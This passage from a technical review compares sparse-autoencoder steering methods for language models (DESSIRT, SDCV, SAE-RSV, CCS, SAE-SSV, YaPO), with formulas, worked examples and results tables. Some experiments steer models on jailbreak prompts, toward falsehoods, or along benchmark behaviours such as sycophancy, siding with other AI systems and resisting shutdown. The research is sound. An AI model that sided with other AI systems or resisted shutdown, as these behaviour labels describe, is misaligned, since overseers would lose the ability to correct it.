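All four rankings score each feature separately. DESSIRT, Morise's method, instead looks for the combination of features that brings the model's firing rates, the shares of activations in which each feature is active, closest to those of a set of target texts. It measures closeness by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

J = Σ [H((p_i + q_i)/2) − ½H(p_i) − ½H(q_i)]

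Here p_i is feature i's firing rate under steering, q_i is its rate in the target texts, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Each term measures how much we learn about which set a text came from by checking whether feature i fired. It is zero when the feature fires at the same rate in both sets. A given difference in rates counts for more when the feature never fires in one of the sets. Rates of 0 and 0.1 contribute 0.052 bits, while rates of 0.5 and 0.6 contribute 0.007 bits, about a seventh as much. A ranking by difference in frequency would score these two features equally.

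To find a steering vector, Morise approximates J by a quadratic function of the feature coefficients z:

J(z) ≈ J(0) + g·z + ½ z·Qz

The slopes g measure how quickly J changes as one adds a little of each feature. The matrix Q contains the curvatures, including how much adding one feature changes the benefit of another. DESSIRT then selects features greedily. At each step, it adds the feature that would lower J most after readjusting the coefficients already chosen. Adding a feature lowers J by e²/(2c), where e is the feature's remaining slope and c is its remaining curvature.

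For example, suppose three features have slopes of −4, −3.9 and −2, and each has a curvature of 1. The first two largely duplicate each other, with an entry of 0.9 in Q, and the third is unrelated to both. Each added alone, they would lower J by 8, 7.6 and 2. DESSIRT selects the first and gives it a coefficient of 4. The second feature's slope becomes −3.9 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.3 and its curvature becomes 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so adding it would lower J by only 0.24. The third would still lower J by 2, so DESSIRT selects it next, whereas a top-k ranking would have taken the first two.

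Neighbor-integrated selection, by contrast, adds features that resemble those already chosen. Both approaches could make sense. DESSIRT readjusts every coefficient, so it can strengthen a direction without adding a near-duplicate. Liu and colleagues take the weights largely from average activations, so they can give a direction more weight by adding similar features. Neither they nor Morise compared the two methods.

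A feature with almost no curvature would get a very large coefficient. To prevent this, Morise computes a second divergence, from a broader set of texts, and excludes any candidate that would push this divergence over a fixed limit. The limit applies only while DESSIRT chooses features, and the user still sets the final steering strength by hand.

### Seven kinds of question

Morise tested the method by having a model ask one question about a debate topic. The instruction did not specify the kind of question, so the kind depended on the steering vector. There were seven kinds, with 10,000 to 16,000 examples of each for computing the firing rates. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, assigned each of 200 answers to one of the seven kinds. The table shows the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that were of the intended kind, including results for SDCV, which uses an SAE to denoise a mean-difference vector,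 and for prompting. The last row gives simple means.

| Kind of question | DESSIRT, layer 20 | SDCV, layer 20 | DESSIRT, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 31 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 0.950 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.640 | 0.755 | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.955 | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 0.995 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
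| Evidence | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.965 | 0.795 | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.865 | 0.858 | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.820 |

DESSIRT beats SDCV on five kinds of question at each layer, but many of the differences are tiny. With 200 answers, a score near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02. Morise also tried 17 steering strengths and two budgets and reports the best result that kept the questions well formed, but did not test the chosen settings on new topics. At layer 31, most of DESSIRT's lead in average score comes from questions about scope.

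At its better layer, DESSIRT beats prompting on five of the seven kinds, which is rare for feature-based steering. Its lead again depends heavily on scope, where prompting scored 0.255. Without scope, DESSIRT averages 0.903 at layer 20 and 0.949 at layer 31, compared with 0.914 for prompting.

The written instruction for scope evidently did not match the judge's definition well, which may explain the low prompting score for scope. To make the examples, Morise had DeepSeek 3.2 write about 16,000 questions of each kind and kept those that the judge assigned to the intended kind. The judge accepted around 90 percent or more for most kinds, but only 64 percent for scope. The steering vectors came from questions that had already passed the judge, so they could reflect its definition, while prompting could rely only on the instruction.

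Results on Llama-3.1-8B were more uneven. DESSIRT scored higher than prompting for evidence (0.850 versus 0.545) but lower for causes (0.440 versus 0.855).

Morise also compared a simpler version of DESSIRT, which uses only the slopes, with the basic method of subtracting features and keeping the largest differences. The task was to make Llama respond safely to 100 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training. Each method used ten features at the same strength. The average harmlessness score, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 4.47 without steering, 4.86 with this version of DESSIRT, and between 4.65 and 4.79 with the other methods.

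Only four of DESSIRT's ten features were obviously related to harmful content, compliance or refusal. The other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Morise suggests that these six affect the context of the conversation instead of representing safety themselves. A reader would have had trouble guessing from the list what the vector does.

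## Can a dictionary remove noise from a mean-difference vector?

SAS, FGAA and DESSIRT replace the mean-difference vector with a new one built from chosen features, so they lose whatever the SAE fails to represent. A more cautious approach, used by two methods from 2025, SDCV and SAE-RSV, is to keep the original vector and use the SAE only to correct it, by weakening features that are there by accident or strengthening those that belong. Both report higher success rates than the plain vector, but there is little evidence that removing noise causes the improvement.

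### How noisy are mean-difference vectors?

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. On many datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior on almost half of the inputs. The paper's hypothesis is that such vectors encode spurious factors, such as whether the answer showing the behavior was "Yes" or "No", or option A or B. These factors explained a large share of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but most of the variation on others remained unexplained, so spurious factors like these can't be the only reason steering is unreliable.

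In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced noise by skewing the topics in the training data. They sorted the training instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topic groups and made two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90 percent of its examples from a single group. Their baseline vector, which is closely related to the mean-difference vector, is the average activation for a concept minus the average over all the concepts.

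With the skewed examples, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic direction. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction raised the score to 0.583, so topic noise accounted for the whole loss. The experiment shows how much damage noise can do, but few real training sets are this lopsided, so it doesn't measure how much noise an ordinary vector contains.

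Hiramatsu and colleagues found noise that no one had deliberately added to their vectors. Steering with a vector computed from answers to medical questions introduced concepts ranging from immune signaling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. Their vector for unsafe responses included a component for refusing requests, which worked against the rest of the vector.

### Deleting noise or amplifying the signal

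SDCV, short for sparse autoencoder-denoised concept vector, comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. The first version of the method has four steps:

1. Encode the last token of every positive and negative example, and average each feature's activation over each set.
2. Score each feature by |Δ_i|, the absolute difference between its two averages, and select the k features with the highest scores.
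3. Rebuild every example's activation from the selected features alone, and add back the original reconstruction error.
4. Compute the mean-difference vector from the rebuilt activations.

Encoding the examples separately, as Mayne and colleagues suggested, avoids the errors of encoding a steering vector directly. The absolute value in the second step keeps features that are more active on the negative examples.

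To see what this does to the vector, one can split the original mean difference into three parts:

v = S + U + E

Here S is the sum of Δ_i d_i over the selected features, U is the same sum over the unselected features, and E is the difference between the average reconstruction errors of the two sets. The third step sets the unselected features to zero, which removes U and leaves S + E as the new vector.

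The conference version works differently. Zhao and colleagues (2026) scale up the activations of the selected features and leave the others in place. If m is the scaling factor and z_i is a feature's activation, each training activation h becomes

h′ = h + (m − 1) Σ z_i d_i

where the sum runs over the selected features. Averaging over the positive and negative examples and subtracting gives

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δ_i d_i = mS + U + E

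The new vector is the old one plus an extra amount of the selected features, so all of the supposed noise remains at its original size.

For example, suppose activations have three dimensions. A corrigibility feature with direction (1, 0, 0) has a difference of 3 between the two sets, a software feature with direction (0, 1, 0) has a difference of 2, and the reconstruction errors differ by (0, 0, 1). The mean-difference vector is then (3, 2, 1). If SDCV selects only the corrigibility feature,

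- the first version gives (3, 0, 1)
- the conference version with m = 4 gives (3, 2, 1) + 3 × (3, 0, 0) = (12, 2, 1)

The second result is more than three times as long as the original vector, so unless one lowers the steering strength to match, some of its effect will come from steering harder. Scaling it down until its first entry is 3 again gives (3, 0.5, 0.25). At equal strength, then, amplifying the selected features has the same effect as dividing everything else by m.

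"Everything else" includes the reconstruction error, which the first version keeps in full. The conference version gives the error less relative weight as the scaling factor m grows. This helps if the error is mostly noise but does harm if the SAE represents the behavior badly and the error contains part of the signal. With m = 1, the conference version returns the ordinary mean-difference vector. As m grows, the direction approaches S alone, the vector you get by subtracting in feature space and keeping the top k features.

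The selection score may have changed as well. Morise, whose reimplementation of SDCV came close to DESSIRT at one of two layers, describes the score as the difference divided by the standard deviation. This counters the bias of raw differences toward common features. In the earlier example, a common feature with a difference of 3 outranked a wedding feature with a difference of 2. If their standard deviations were 10 and 1, they would score 0.3 and 2, and the wedding feature would rank higher.

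### SDCV on six behaviors

Zhao and colleagues tested the first version on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25, using an SAE with 131,072 features. They computed each vector from 290 to 1,000 pairs of multiple-choice answers and tested it on 50 open-ended questions per behavior. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer showed the behavior. The table gives the increase in the share of answers that did, compared with the unsteered model, in percentage points. One question is 2 points. The last row is a simple mean.

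| Behavior | Mean difference | SDCV, k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Accepting shutdown | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

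With the best k for each behavior, SDCV gains between 4 and 10 points on five behaviors and loses 2 on refusal. But some of this gain is probably luck from picking the best of four values of k. With k fixed at 1,000, the best single value, SDCV succeeds on 11 more of the 300 questions than the mean difference does, and with k fixed at 5,000 it succeeds on two fewer.

When Zhao and colleagues applied the same filter before training a linear probe, the average was lower than the plain probe's at all four values of k. The score for siding with other AI systems fell from 24 points to between 4 and 12. On Gemma-2-2B, with three behaviors and k between 10 and 100, the results also depend on k. With 50 features, SDCV beat the mean difference by 10 points on one behavior and 8 on another, and lost by 2 on the third. With 100 features, it beat the mean difference by 2 points on one, lost by 2 on another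 and tied on the third.

SDCV may also delete very little when k is in the thousands. A feature that is inactive on all the examples contributes nothing to the mean difference, so once k exceeds the number of features that are ever active, the method returns the original vector. In the SAE-RSV experiments, which used 50 pairs per behavior, only about 112 features on average were more active on the positive examples. Zhao and colleagues had more pairs and a larger dictionary, so they would have found more such features, but 10,000 could still include nearly all the features that matter to the mean difference. If so, the 8-point gains in the last column probably reflect small changes in the vector that happened to change a few answers.

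To test whether the unselected features are harmful, Zhao and colleagues put them back in increasing amounts. In the notation above, the vector becomes

S + sU + E

where s is a scale factor that runs from 0 to 12 in their plots. Success generally fell as s increased, with some exceptions. But the ordinary mean-difference vector corresponds to s = 1. At s = 12, the unselected features have twelve times their natural weight, and many directions would spoil the output if one amplified them that much. Whether these features do harm at their natural weight depends on the comparison between s = 0 and s = 1, which the table already makes, with mixed results.

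The conference version reports gains of 4 to 16 percent across the six behaviors, with no loss of relevance to the topic. These gains are larger and more consistent than the first version's. They come from a method that deletes no features, so they are better evidence that amplifying the selected features helps than that the other features do harm.

### Sorting features by their descriptions

SDCV uses statistics to identify noise, so it needs enough examples to estimate the averages. Ranking features by activation can also miss useful ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu and colleagues compared features with the direction of a linear probe trained on the same examples. Similarity dropped quickly down the ranking, but several low-ranked features still pointed close to the probe's direction.

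Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used the features' automatic descriptions instead. Their method, SAE-RSV, starts from a mean-difference vector v computed from only 50 pairs and adjusts it in four steps:

1. Encode the examples, and list every feature that is more active on average on the positive ones.
2. Give GPT-4o mini a definition of the behavior and each feature's description, and have it answer yes or no to whether the feature is relevant. Features with a "no" count as noise.
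3. Search the rest of the dictionary for relevant features that the examples did not activate. A text-embedding model turns each description into a vector. A feature scores high if its description is similar to those of the relevant features and unlike those of the noisy ones. GPT-4o mini then checks the top candidates.
4. Combine the results into a new steering vector:

v′ = α₁v − α₂n + α₃u

The vector u is the unweighted average of the decoder directions found in the third step. The noise vector n is the average of the noisy features' decoder directions, weighted by each feature's average activation on the positive examples.

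Subtracting n is not the same as taking the noise out of v. A feature's share of v depends on the difference between the positive and negative examples, while its share of n depends only on the positive ones. Suppose there are two noisy features. A punctuation feature averages 20 on the positive examples and 19 on the negative ones, and a feature for video games averages 5 and 0. The mean-difference vector contains 1 unit of punctuation and 5 units of video games, but the weights in n are 0.8 and 0.2. With α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 10, which are Wang and colleagues' settings for sycophancy, the new vector contains

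- punctuation: 5 × 1 − 10 × 0.8 = −3
- video games: 5 × 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 23

The subtraction pushes the first feature below zero, so the vector now steers away from punctuation, while most of the second feature remains. These activations are invented, and the error may be smaller with real ones. Removing exactly the noise that the examples introduced would require weighting each noisy feature by its difference Δ_i and using the same strength for both terms.

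### What the 93.6 and 42.2 percent measure

Wang and colleagues report that over 93.6 percent of the features in the original vectors are noise, and that these vectors capture only 42.2 percent of the relevant features. On average, the first step found 104 noisy features and 7.6 relevant ones, so about 93 percent were noise. The third step added another 10.4 relevant features, for a total of 18, and 7.6 is 42.2 percent of 18.

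The first percentage counts features without regard to their size. A vector with 104 weak noisy features and eight strong relevant ones could still point mostly in the right direction. The second percentage depends on how many candidates the search considered, which Wang and colleagues tuned for each behavior, from 15 to 500. A wider search might have found more relevant features and lowered the percentage.

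Both figures also depend on GPT-4o mini's reading of automatically generated feature descriptions, which AxBench showed to be poor guides to what a feature detects. For sycophancy, GPT-4o mini accepted features with descriptions such as "expressions of consensus or agreement", although people also agree when they have good reason to. One feature, described as "expressions of agreement or affirmation in conversations", counts as relevant to both sycophancy and corrigibility. A corrigibility question in the test asks whether the model would consent to having its goals changed, so a vector that just makes the model say yes would do well on it.

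### Does removal or addition do the work?

Wang and colleagues tested SAE-RSV on the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, using an SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 25 and 50 open-ended questions per behavior. These are the success rates in percent, including versions that only subtract the noise or only add the missing features:

| Method | Sycophancy | Corrigibility | Hallucination | Short-term reward | Accepting shutdown | Average |
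|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 | 88 | 2 | 24 | 72 | 37.6 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 86 | 10 | 34 | 78 | 45.6 |
| LoRA | 10 | 94 | 10 | 38 | 80 | 46.4 |
| Mean difference, noise subtracted | 24 | 90 | 12 | 38 | 82 | 49.2 |
| Mean difference, features added | 30 | 94 | 16 | 40 | 84 | 52.8 |
| SAE-RSV | 34 | 98 | 18 | 44 | 88 | 56.4 |

SAE-RSV scores highest on every behavior. On sycophancy, its lead over the mean difference is seven questions out of 50, which could easily be luck. Over all five behaviors, the lead is 27 questions out of 250. If we treat the results as independent samples, that is about three standard errors, which would be hard to explain by chance alone.

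Two thirds of the improvement comes from adding features. Subtracting noise raises the average by 3.6 points, adding features raises it by 7.2, and doing both raises it by 10.8. The gain from subtraction is nine questions out of 250, only about one standard error. Subtraction improves every behavior, but by just one or two questions each. Subtraction also makes the text slightly more repetitive, while adding features makes it slightly less so.

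The tuning casts doubt on the size of the improvement. Wang and colleagues tuned three strengths and the number of candidate features for each behavior. For corrigibility, they published the success rates of 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. The rates range from 86 to 98 percent and average 90.4. The 98 percent in their main results is the highest of these rates, so they seem to have chosen the settings using the same questions they used for scoring. The average rate is 4.4 points higher than the mean difference's, compared with the reported 12, and 2.4 points higher than the unsteered model's.

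The training format may be another advantage. Panickssery and colleagues put the answer letter in the model's reply. Wang and colleagues moved it into the user's message and found that this greatly improved steering, but they don't make clear whether they also made this change for the mean-difference baseline.

The comparison with LoRA is not very informative either. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions, then tested it on open-ended ones. As they point out, the fine-tuned model sometimes kept answering in the multiple-choice format, and its text was much more repetitive. The result shows that SAE-RSV works better than LoRA under this change of task, but not that it would beat LoRA trained on written answers. They told the unsteered model only to be a helpful assistant, so they did not compare steering with asking for the behavior in the prompt.

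On sycophancy, SAE-RSV with 10 training examples matched the mean-difference vector with 1,000. This is probably because the method also draws supervision from a written definition of the behavior, which GPT-4o mini uses to pick features from the dictionary. If so, it may matter little how well the examples represent the behavior. Steering with the added features u alone would test this, but the ablation always includes the mean-difference vector. It also has no control that adds or subtracts the same number of random features, so we can't tell how much the descriptions contribute.

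### Removing noise without a dictionary

Labelled examples of other concepts can also show which parts of a vector are noise. Xenos and colleagues do this with contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which requires no dictionary. They first subtract the average over all the concepts from every activation. For each concept c, they then compute the matrix

S_c = (1/n) Σ h hᵀ

which records how large the n centered activations are in every direction. For the target concept t, they subtract r times the average matrix of the other concepts:

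A = S_t − r S̄_other

They keep the k directions in which A is largest, its leading eigenvectors, and delete the rest of the steering vector.

For example, suppose the target's activations have an average squared size of 10 in the first dimension and 5 in the second, and the other concepts' activations have 1 and 6. With r = 1, the differences are 9 and −1. If k = 1, CCS keeps only the first dimension, so a steering vector of (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). CCS drops the second dimension because the other concepts vary along it more than the target does, as they would if it represented topic or length.

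In the experiment with planted topics, CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed examples, 88 percent of its score on the balanced ones. Its vector was almost perpendicular to the topic direction, although the method had no topic labels. In the main test on AxBench concepts, using Gemma-2-9B, CCS scored 0.84, the mean-difference vector 0.48, and prompting 1.03. CCS still scored 0.70 with the same k and r for every concept. Xenos and colleagues counted only steering strengths at which the answers stayed fluent and relevant, and used a different judge from Wu and colleagues, so these scores are not comparable with the original AxBench results.

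Xenos and colleagues did not test any SAE method, and neither SDCV nor SAE-RSV has been compared with CCS, so it is unknown which approach removes noise better. CCS needs labelled examples of several other concepts, which a user interested in a single behavior may not have. A dictionary also gives the deleted parts a description that a person can check. A projection like the one in CCS can only remove components from a vector, while most of SAE-RSV's improvement came from adding features that the original 50 pairs had not activated.

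## Does it help to train the steering vector in the dictionary's coordinates?

Most of the methods so far compute a steering vector from averages, without testing along the way whether it makes the model write the intended text. The alternative is to train the vector by freezing the model and the SAE, defining a loss on labelled examples, and adjusting the vector by gradient descent until the loss is small. The vector can have one number per dimension of the activation (a dense vector) or one per feature in the dictionary. Kharlapenko and colleagues used one per feature when they cleaned their task vectors.

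If v lists how much of each feature to add, the later layers of the model receive

h′ = h + Dv

so only the sum Dv matters to them. A dictionary with 65,000 features has far more decoder directions than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, so practically any dense vector equals Dv for some v. Training over all the features therefore can't find a vector that ordinary training couldn't also find. The dictionary can still make a difference if the method limits v to a few features or lets the change depend on which features are already active. It can also change how quickly training gets anywhere. To find out whether it helps, one needs a dense vector trained on the same examples with the same loss, and few papers include one.

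### Training on a few selected features

He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, use the labels twice, to choose the features and then to train a vector limited to them:

1. Encode the labelled examples. For every feature, divide the variance between the two classes by the variance within them, and keep the 128 features with the highest ratio.
2. Train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples, using only these features, and average their weights.
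3. Keep the features with the largest average weights, stopping at the smallest number that separates the classes best.
4. Take the difference between the class averages on these features, scale it to length 1, and train it from there.

The training loss is

L = ‖z′ − μ₊‖² − ‖z′ − μ₋‖² + 0.5 L_LM + 0.01‖v‖₁

Here z′ = z + v is the encoding of a negative example after steering, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average encodings of the positive and negative classes. The first two terms reward moving z′ toward μ₊ and away from μ₋. L_LM is a language-modeling loss, which He and colleagues describe only as a penalty on degraded text. The last term pushes small weights toward zero.

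The two distance terms do less than they seem to. Multiplying out the squares gives

‖z′ − μ₊‖² − ‖z′ − μ₋‖² = −2 z′ · (μ₊ − μ₋) + constant

The gradient of these terms with respect to v is therefore constant and points along the mean difference of the selected features. The terms lengthen the vector without limit but never turn it away from the mean difference. Apart from the small sparsity penalty, only the language-modeling loss can do that.

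He and colleagues' ablation fits this. On sentiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the full method succeeded on 63.2 percent of outputs, and 13.3 percent were incoherent or off-task. Without the language-modeling loss, success fell to 28.6 percent and incoherent or off-task outputs rose to 43.3 percent, as expected if the vector had grown too long. The untrained starting vector succeeded on only 13.7 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for the unsteered model. But that vector has length 1, while the trained vector's largest weight by magnitude is −6.76. Unless He and colleagues raised the steering strength to compensate, much of the apparent benefit of training could come from the trained vector's greater length.

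They tested three tasks on base models: turning negative movie reviews positive, turning left-leaning political statements right-leaning, and making the model state falsehoods. The table gives the success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along directions found by linear classifiers.

| Model | Task | SAE-SSV | Mean difference | ITI |
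|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment | 63.2 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politics | 60.5 | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Falsehood | 34.1 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sentiment | 52.8 | 39.6 | 41.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Politics | 61.3 | 45.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Falsehood | 31.7 | 24.6 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sentiment | 48.5 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Politics | 55.0 | 39.3 | 33.8 |
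| Gemma-2-9B | Falsehood | 27.2 | 19.8 | 21.4 |

SAE-SSV beats the better of the two baselines by 3 to 18 points in every row. Two other baselines, based on principal components, did even worse. On sentiment and politics, SAE-SSV also kept vocabulary about as varied as in the unsteered text, while the mean difference and ITI reduced its variety.

The vectors transferred to other datasets, but they also made more answers unusable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, steering raised the share of false answers from 32.4 to 48.9 percent and the share of incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant answers from 9.8 to 41.3 percent. About two thirds of the answers that stopped being true became unusable rather than false.

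Some of the learned features relate to the task. For sentiment on Llama, the two largest weights are negative and belong to features described as "Negative sentiments towards characters in movies" and criticism of performance or quality. Others are harder to interpret, such as punctuation in fourth place and legal injunctions in sixth. In the same model's falsehood vector, the second-largest weight is on a feature for misinformation and contradictions, but a feature for dental health has nearly as large a weight with the opposite sign. The descriptions were generated automatically, so some of the oddities may come from bad labels. Still, a reader would have trouble guessing the task from the falsehood list alone.

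None of the baselines in the SAE-SSV experiments is a dense vector trained with the same loss. Such a vector could have been a much stronger baseline than the mean difference, as ReFT-r1 was on AxBench. The results show that this kind of training beats simple averages, but not how much the dictionary contributed.

### The same objective with and without a dictionary

Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, come much closer to the comparison one wants. They start from BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), a 2024 method that trains a dense vector on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. YaPO trains a vector of feature weights on the same pairs with the same kind of objective:

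L = −log σ( sβ [ log π(y₊ | h′)/π(y₊ | h) − log π(y₋ | h′)/π(y₋ | h) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and π is the probability that the model gives to an answer with the steered activation h′ or the original activation h. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The sign s is +1 or −1 at random. When it is −1, training reverses the vector and rewards it for favoring the rejected answer, so that the vector works in both directions. (The published formula lacks the minus sign in front, which must be a slip, because minimizing it as printed would favor the wrong answer.)

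A vector with no effect has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and steering doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracketed term is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

BiPO uses h′ = h + sv. YaPO encodes the activation, adds the feature weights, sets negative results to zero, decodes, and restores the reconstruction error e:

h′ = D ReLU(z + sλv) + c + e

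where λ is the steering strength, fixed at 1 in the training algorithm. The ReLU makes suppression depend on the token. Suppose a feature has a weight of −5. On a token where its activation is 8, steering lowers it to 3. Where it is 2, steering lowers it to 0, and where it is already 0, nothing happens. A dense vector would subtract the same amount everywhere.

Bounhar and colleagues tested both methods on cultural knowledge. Their benchmark has about 45,000 questions on everyday customs in fifteen countries or regions and five languages, such as which dessert families usually eat after lunch. Half of the questions name the country, and in the other half the model must infer it from dialect and context. A Google Gemini model wrote the answers, and the researchers filtered them. The vectors act at layer 15 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, where the SAE has about 65,000 features.

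The table shows averages for each language when both kinds of question are mixed. Multiple-choice scores are percentages of correct answers, and a language model rated the open-ended answers on a ten-point scale. The last row is a simple mean.

| Language | Choice: unsteered | Choice: mean difference | Choice: BiPO | Choice: YaPO | Open: unsteered | Open: mean difference | Open: BiPO | Open: YaPO |
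|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7 | 46.1 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 6.55 | 3.63 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 24.8 | 38.2 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 5.57 | 2.64 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Portuguese | 24.1 | 41.0 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 31.0 | 50.2 | 32.3 | 56.8 | 4.24 | 2.25 | 4.46 | 5.21 |
| Average | 27.0 | 39.1 | 30.4 | 42.6 | 4.97 | 2.64 | 5.24 | 5.27 |

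YaPO beats BiPO on multiple choice in every language, by 12 points on average. On open-ended answers the two are level overall, with BiPO ahead in English, Spanish and Portuguese and YaPO ahead in Arabic and Hindi. YaPO's open-ended score in English is lower than the unsteered model's. SAS, which involves no training, scored 37.7 on multiple choice and 5.01 on open-ended answers.

The advantage did not carry over to the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, on which Bounhar and colleagues tested only Arabic. BiPO scored 26.5 percent on multiple choice and 5.60 on open-ended answers, while YaPO scored 25.6 percent and 5.67. SAS had the best open-ended score, 5.94, but they tuned its strength and did not tune the two trained methods. On four other behaviors, including hallucination and power-seeking, scored from 1 to 4, BiPO averaged 1.68 and YaPO 1.76 on the smaller model, and both averaged 1.43 on the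 larger one.

Neither method did much damage to general knowledge. The unsteered 2B model scored 57.58 percent on MMLU. The averages for each language stayed between 57.5 and 57.7 percent with BiPO's vectors and between 57.1 and 57.3 percent with YaPO's. BiPO's dense vectors disturbed the model slightly less, but a difference of half a point hardly matters. Both trained methods also tolerated higher steering strengths than the mean difference and SAS did, probably because of the training rather than the dictionary.

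### Why did the dense vector learn so slowly?

YaPO trained much faster than BiPO. Its loss fell below 0.1 in fewer than 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues attribute this to disentangled features, which they say give cleaner gradients.

YaPO may instead have learned faster mainly because it took larger steps, if both methods used the same learning rate. Bounhar and colleagues list one learning rate and no separate one for BiPO. They trained with AdamW, an optimizer that moves each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small its gradient, and YaPO has many more numbers to move. Suppose ten features all have decoder directions along the same dimension. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the ten changes in one step can add up to move the activation by 0.005 along that dimension. A dense vector has a single number for that dimension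 and moves by 0.0005. Real decoder directions are more varied, but their effects still accumulate because the optimizer moves every coefficient in whichever direction lowers the loss.

The multiple-choice results also suggest that BiPO was poorly tuned. On questions about Nepal, the unsteered model scored 41.6 percent, BiPO 42.1, the mean difference 64.9 and YaPO 70.6. The mean-difference vector is dense, like BiPO's, so a dense vector can score well above what BiPO's training reached. The mean difference beat BiPO on multiple choice in four of the five languages. BiPO also had little effect on MMLU, as we would expect if training had barely changed its vector. Raising BiPO's learning rate, or training YaPO with a dictionary of random directions, would show whether the learned features matter.

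YaPO's vectors may not be easy to interpret either. They are trained in a sparse autoencoder's feature space, but the objective has no sparsity penalty, so the vectors themselves may not be sparse. Bounhar and colleagues don't list any of the features the vectors use or report how many there are.

### A second comparison, inside the attention heads

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, also ran sparse and dense versions of one objective. They worked on query activations, the vectors that attention heads use to look up earlier tokens, and trained a small SAE for every head at one layer. Their method computes a new adjustment for each prompt instead of learning a fixed vector. It encodes the model's first answer, then takes gradient steps that move the features closer to the target class's average encoding, relative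 to the averages of the other classes. The steps shrink as the target average becomes clearly the closest to the features. The dense version does the same without an SAE.

In one task, three models had to write a short, long, or safe path through a grid, where a safe path was one that touched few walls. The sparse version succeeded more often in all nine combinations of model and path type, but only by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. For short paths on a Qwen model, it succeeded 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent for the dense version. The sparse version also broke the rules of the grid 0.5 to 6.6 points less often. In a second task, the model had to give programming feedback at one of six levels of cognitive complexity, from recalling facts to creating something new. GPT-4o recognized the intended level in 25.4 percent of sparse outputs and 21.1 percent of dense ones.

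These gains are small but consistent, and are better evidence for sparse coordinates than YaPO's learning speed. Replacing the sparsity penalty in the SAE with one that doesn't produce sparse codes also made steering drift more relative to the classes it wasn't targeting. However, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas fine-tuned each model on the task and then trained the SAEs on its activations. Their dictionaries were therefore fitted to the task, and the results may not hold for a general dictionary such as Gemma Scope. (Their baseline named SAE-SSV is a fixed mean difference of query features, not He and colleagues' trained vector.)

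### An adapter that picks features token by token

A fixed vector makes the same request on every token. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, instead train a small network, an adapter, that reads the activation and decides which features to change:

a = Wh + b

v = sign(a) · max(|a| − τ, 0)

The matrix W, the bias b and the thresholds τ are learned. With a threshold of 2, an output of 5 raises the feature by 3, an output of −5 lowers it by 3, and an output of 1 does not change it. The adapter then applies the same encode-add-decode step to the activation as YaPO.

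Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on UltraFeedback, a general set of preferred and rejected answers, with a loss called SimPO:

L = −log σ( β [ mean log p(y₊) − mean log p(y₋) ] − γ )

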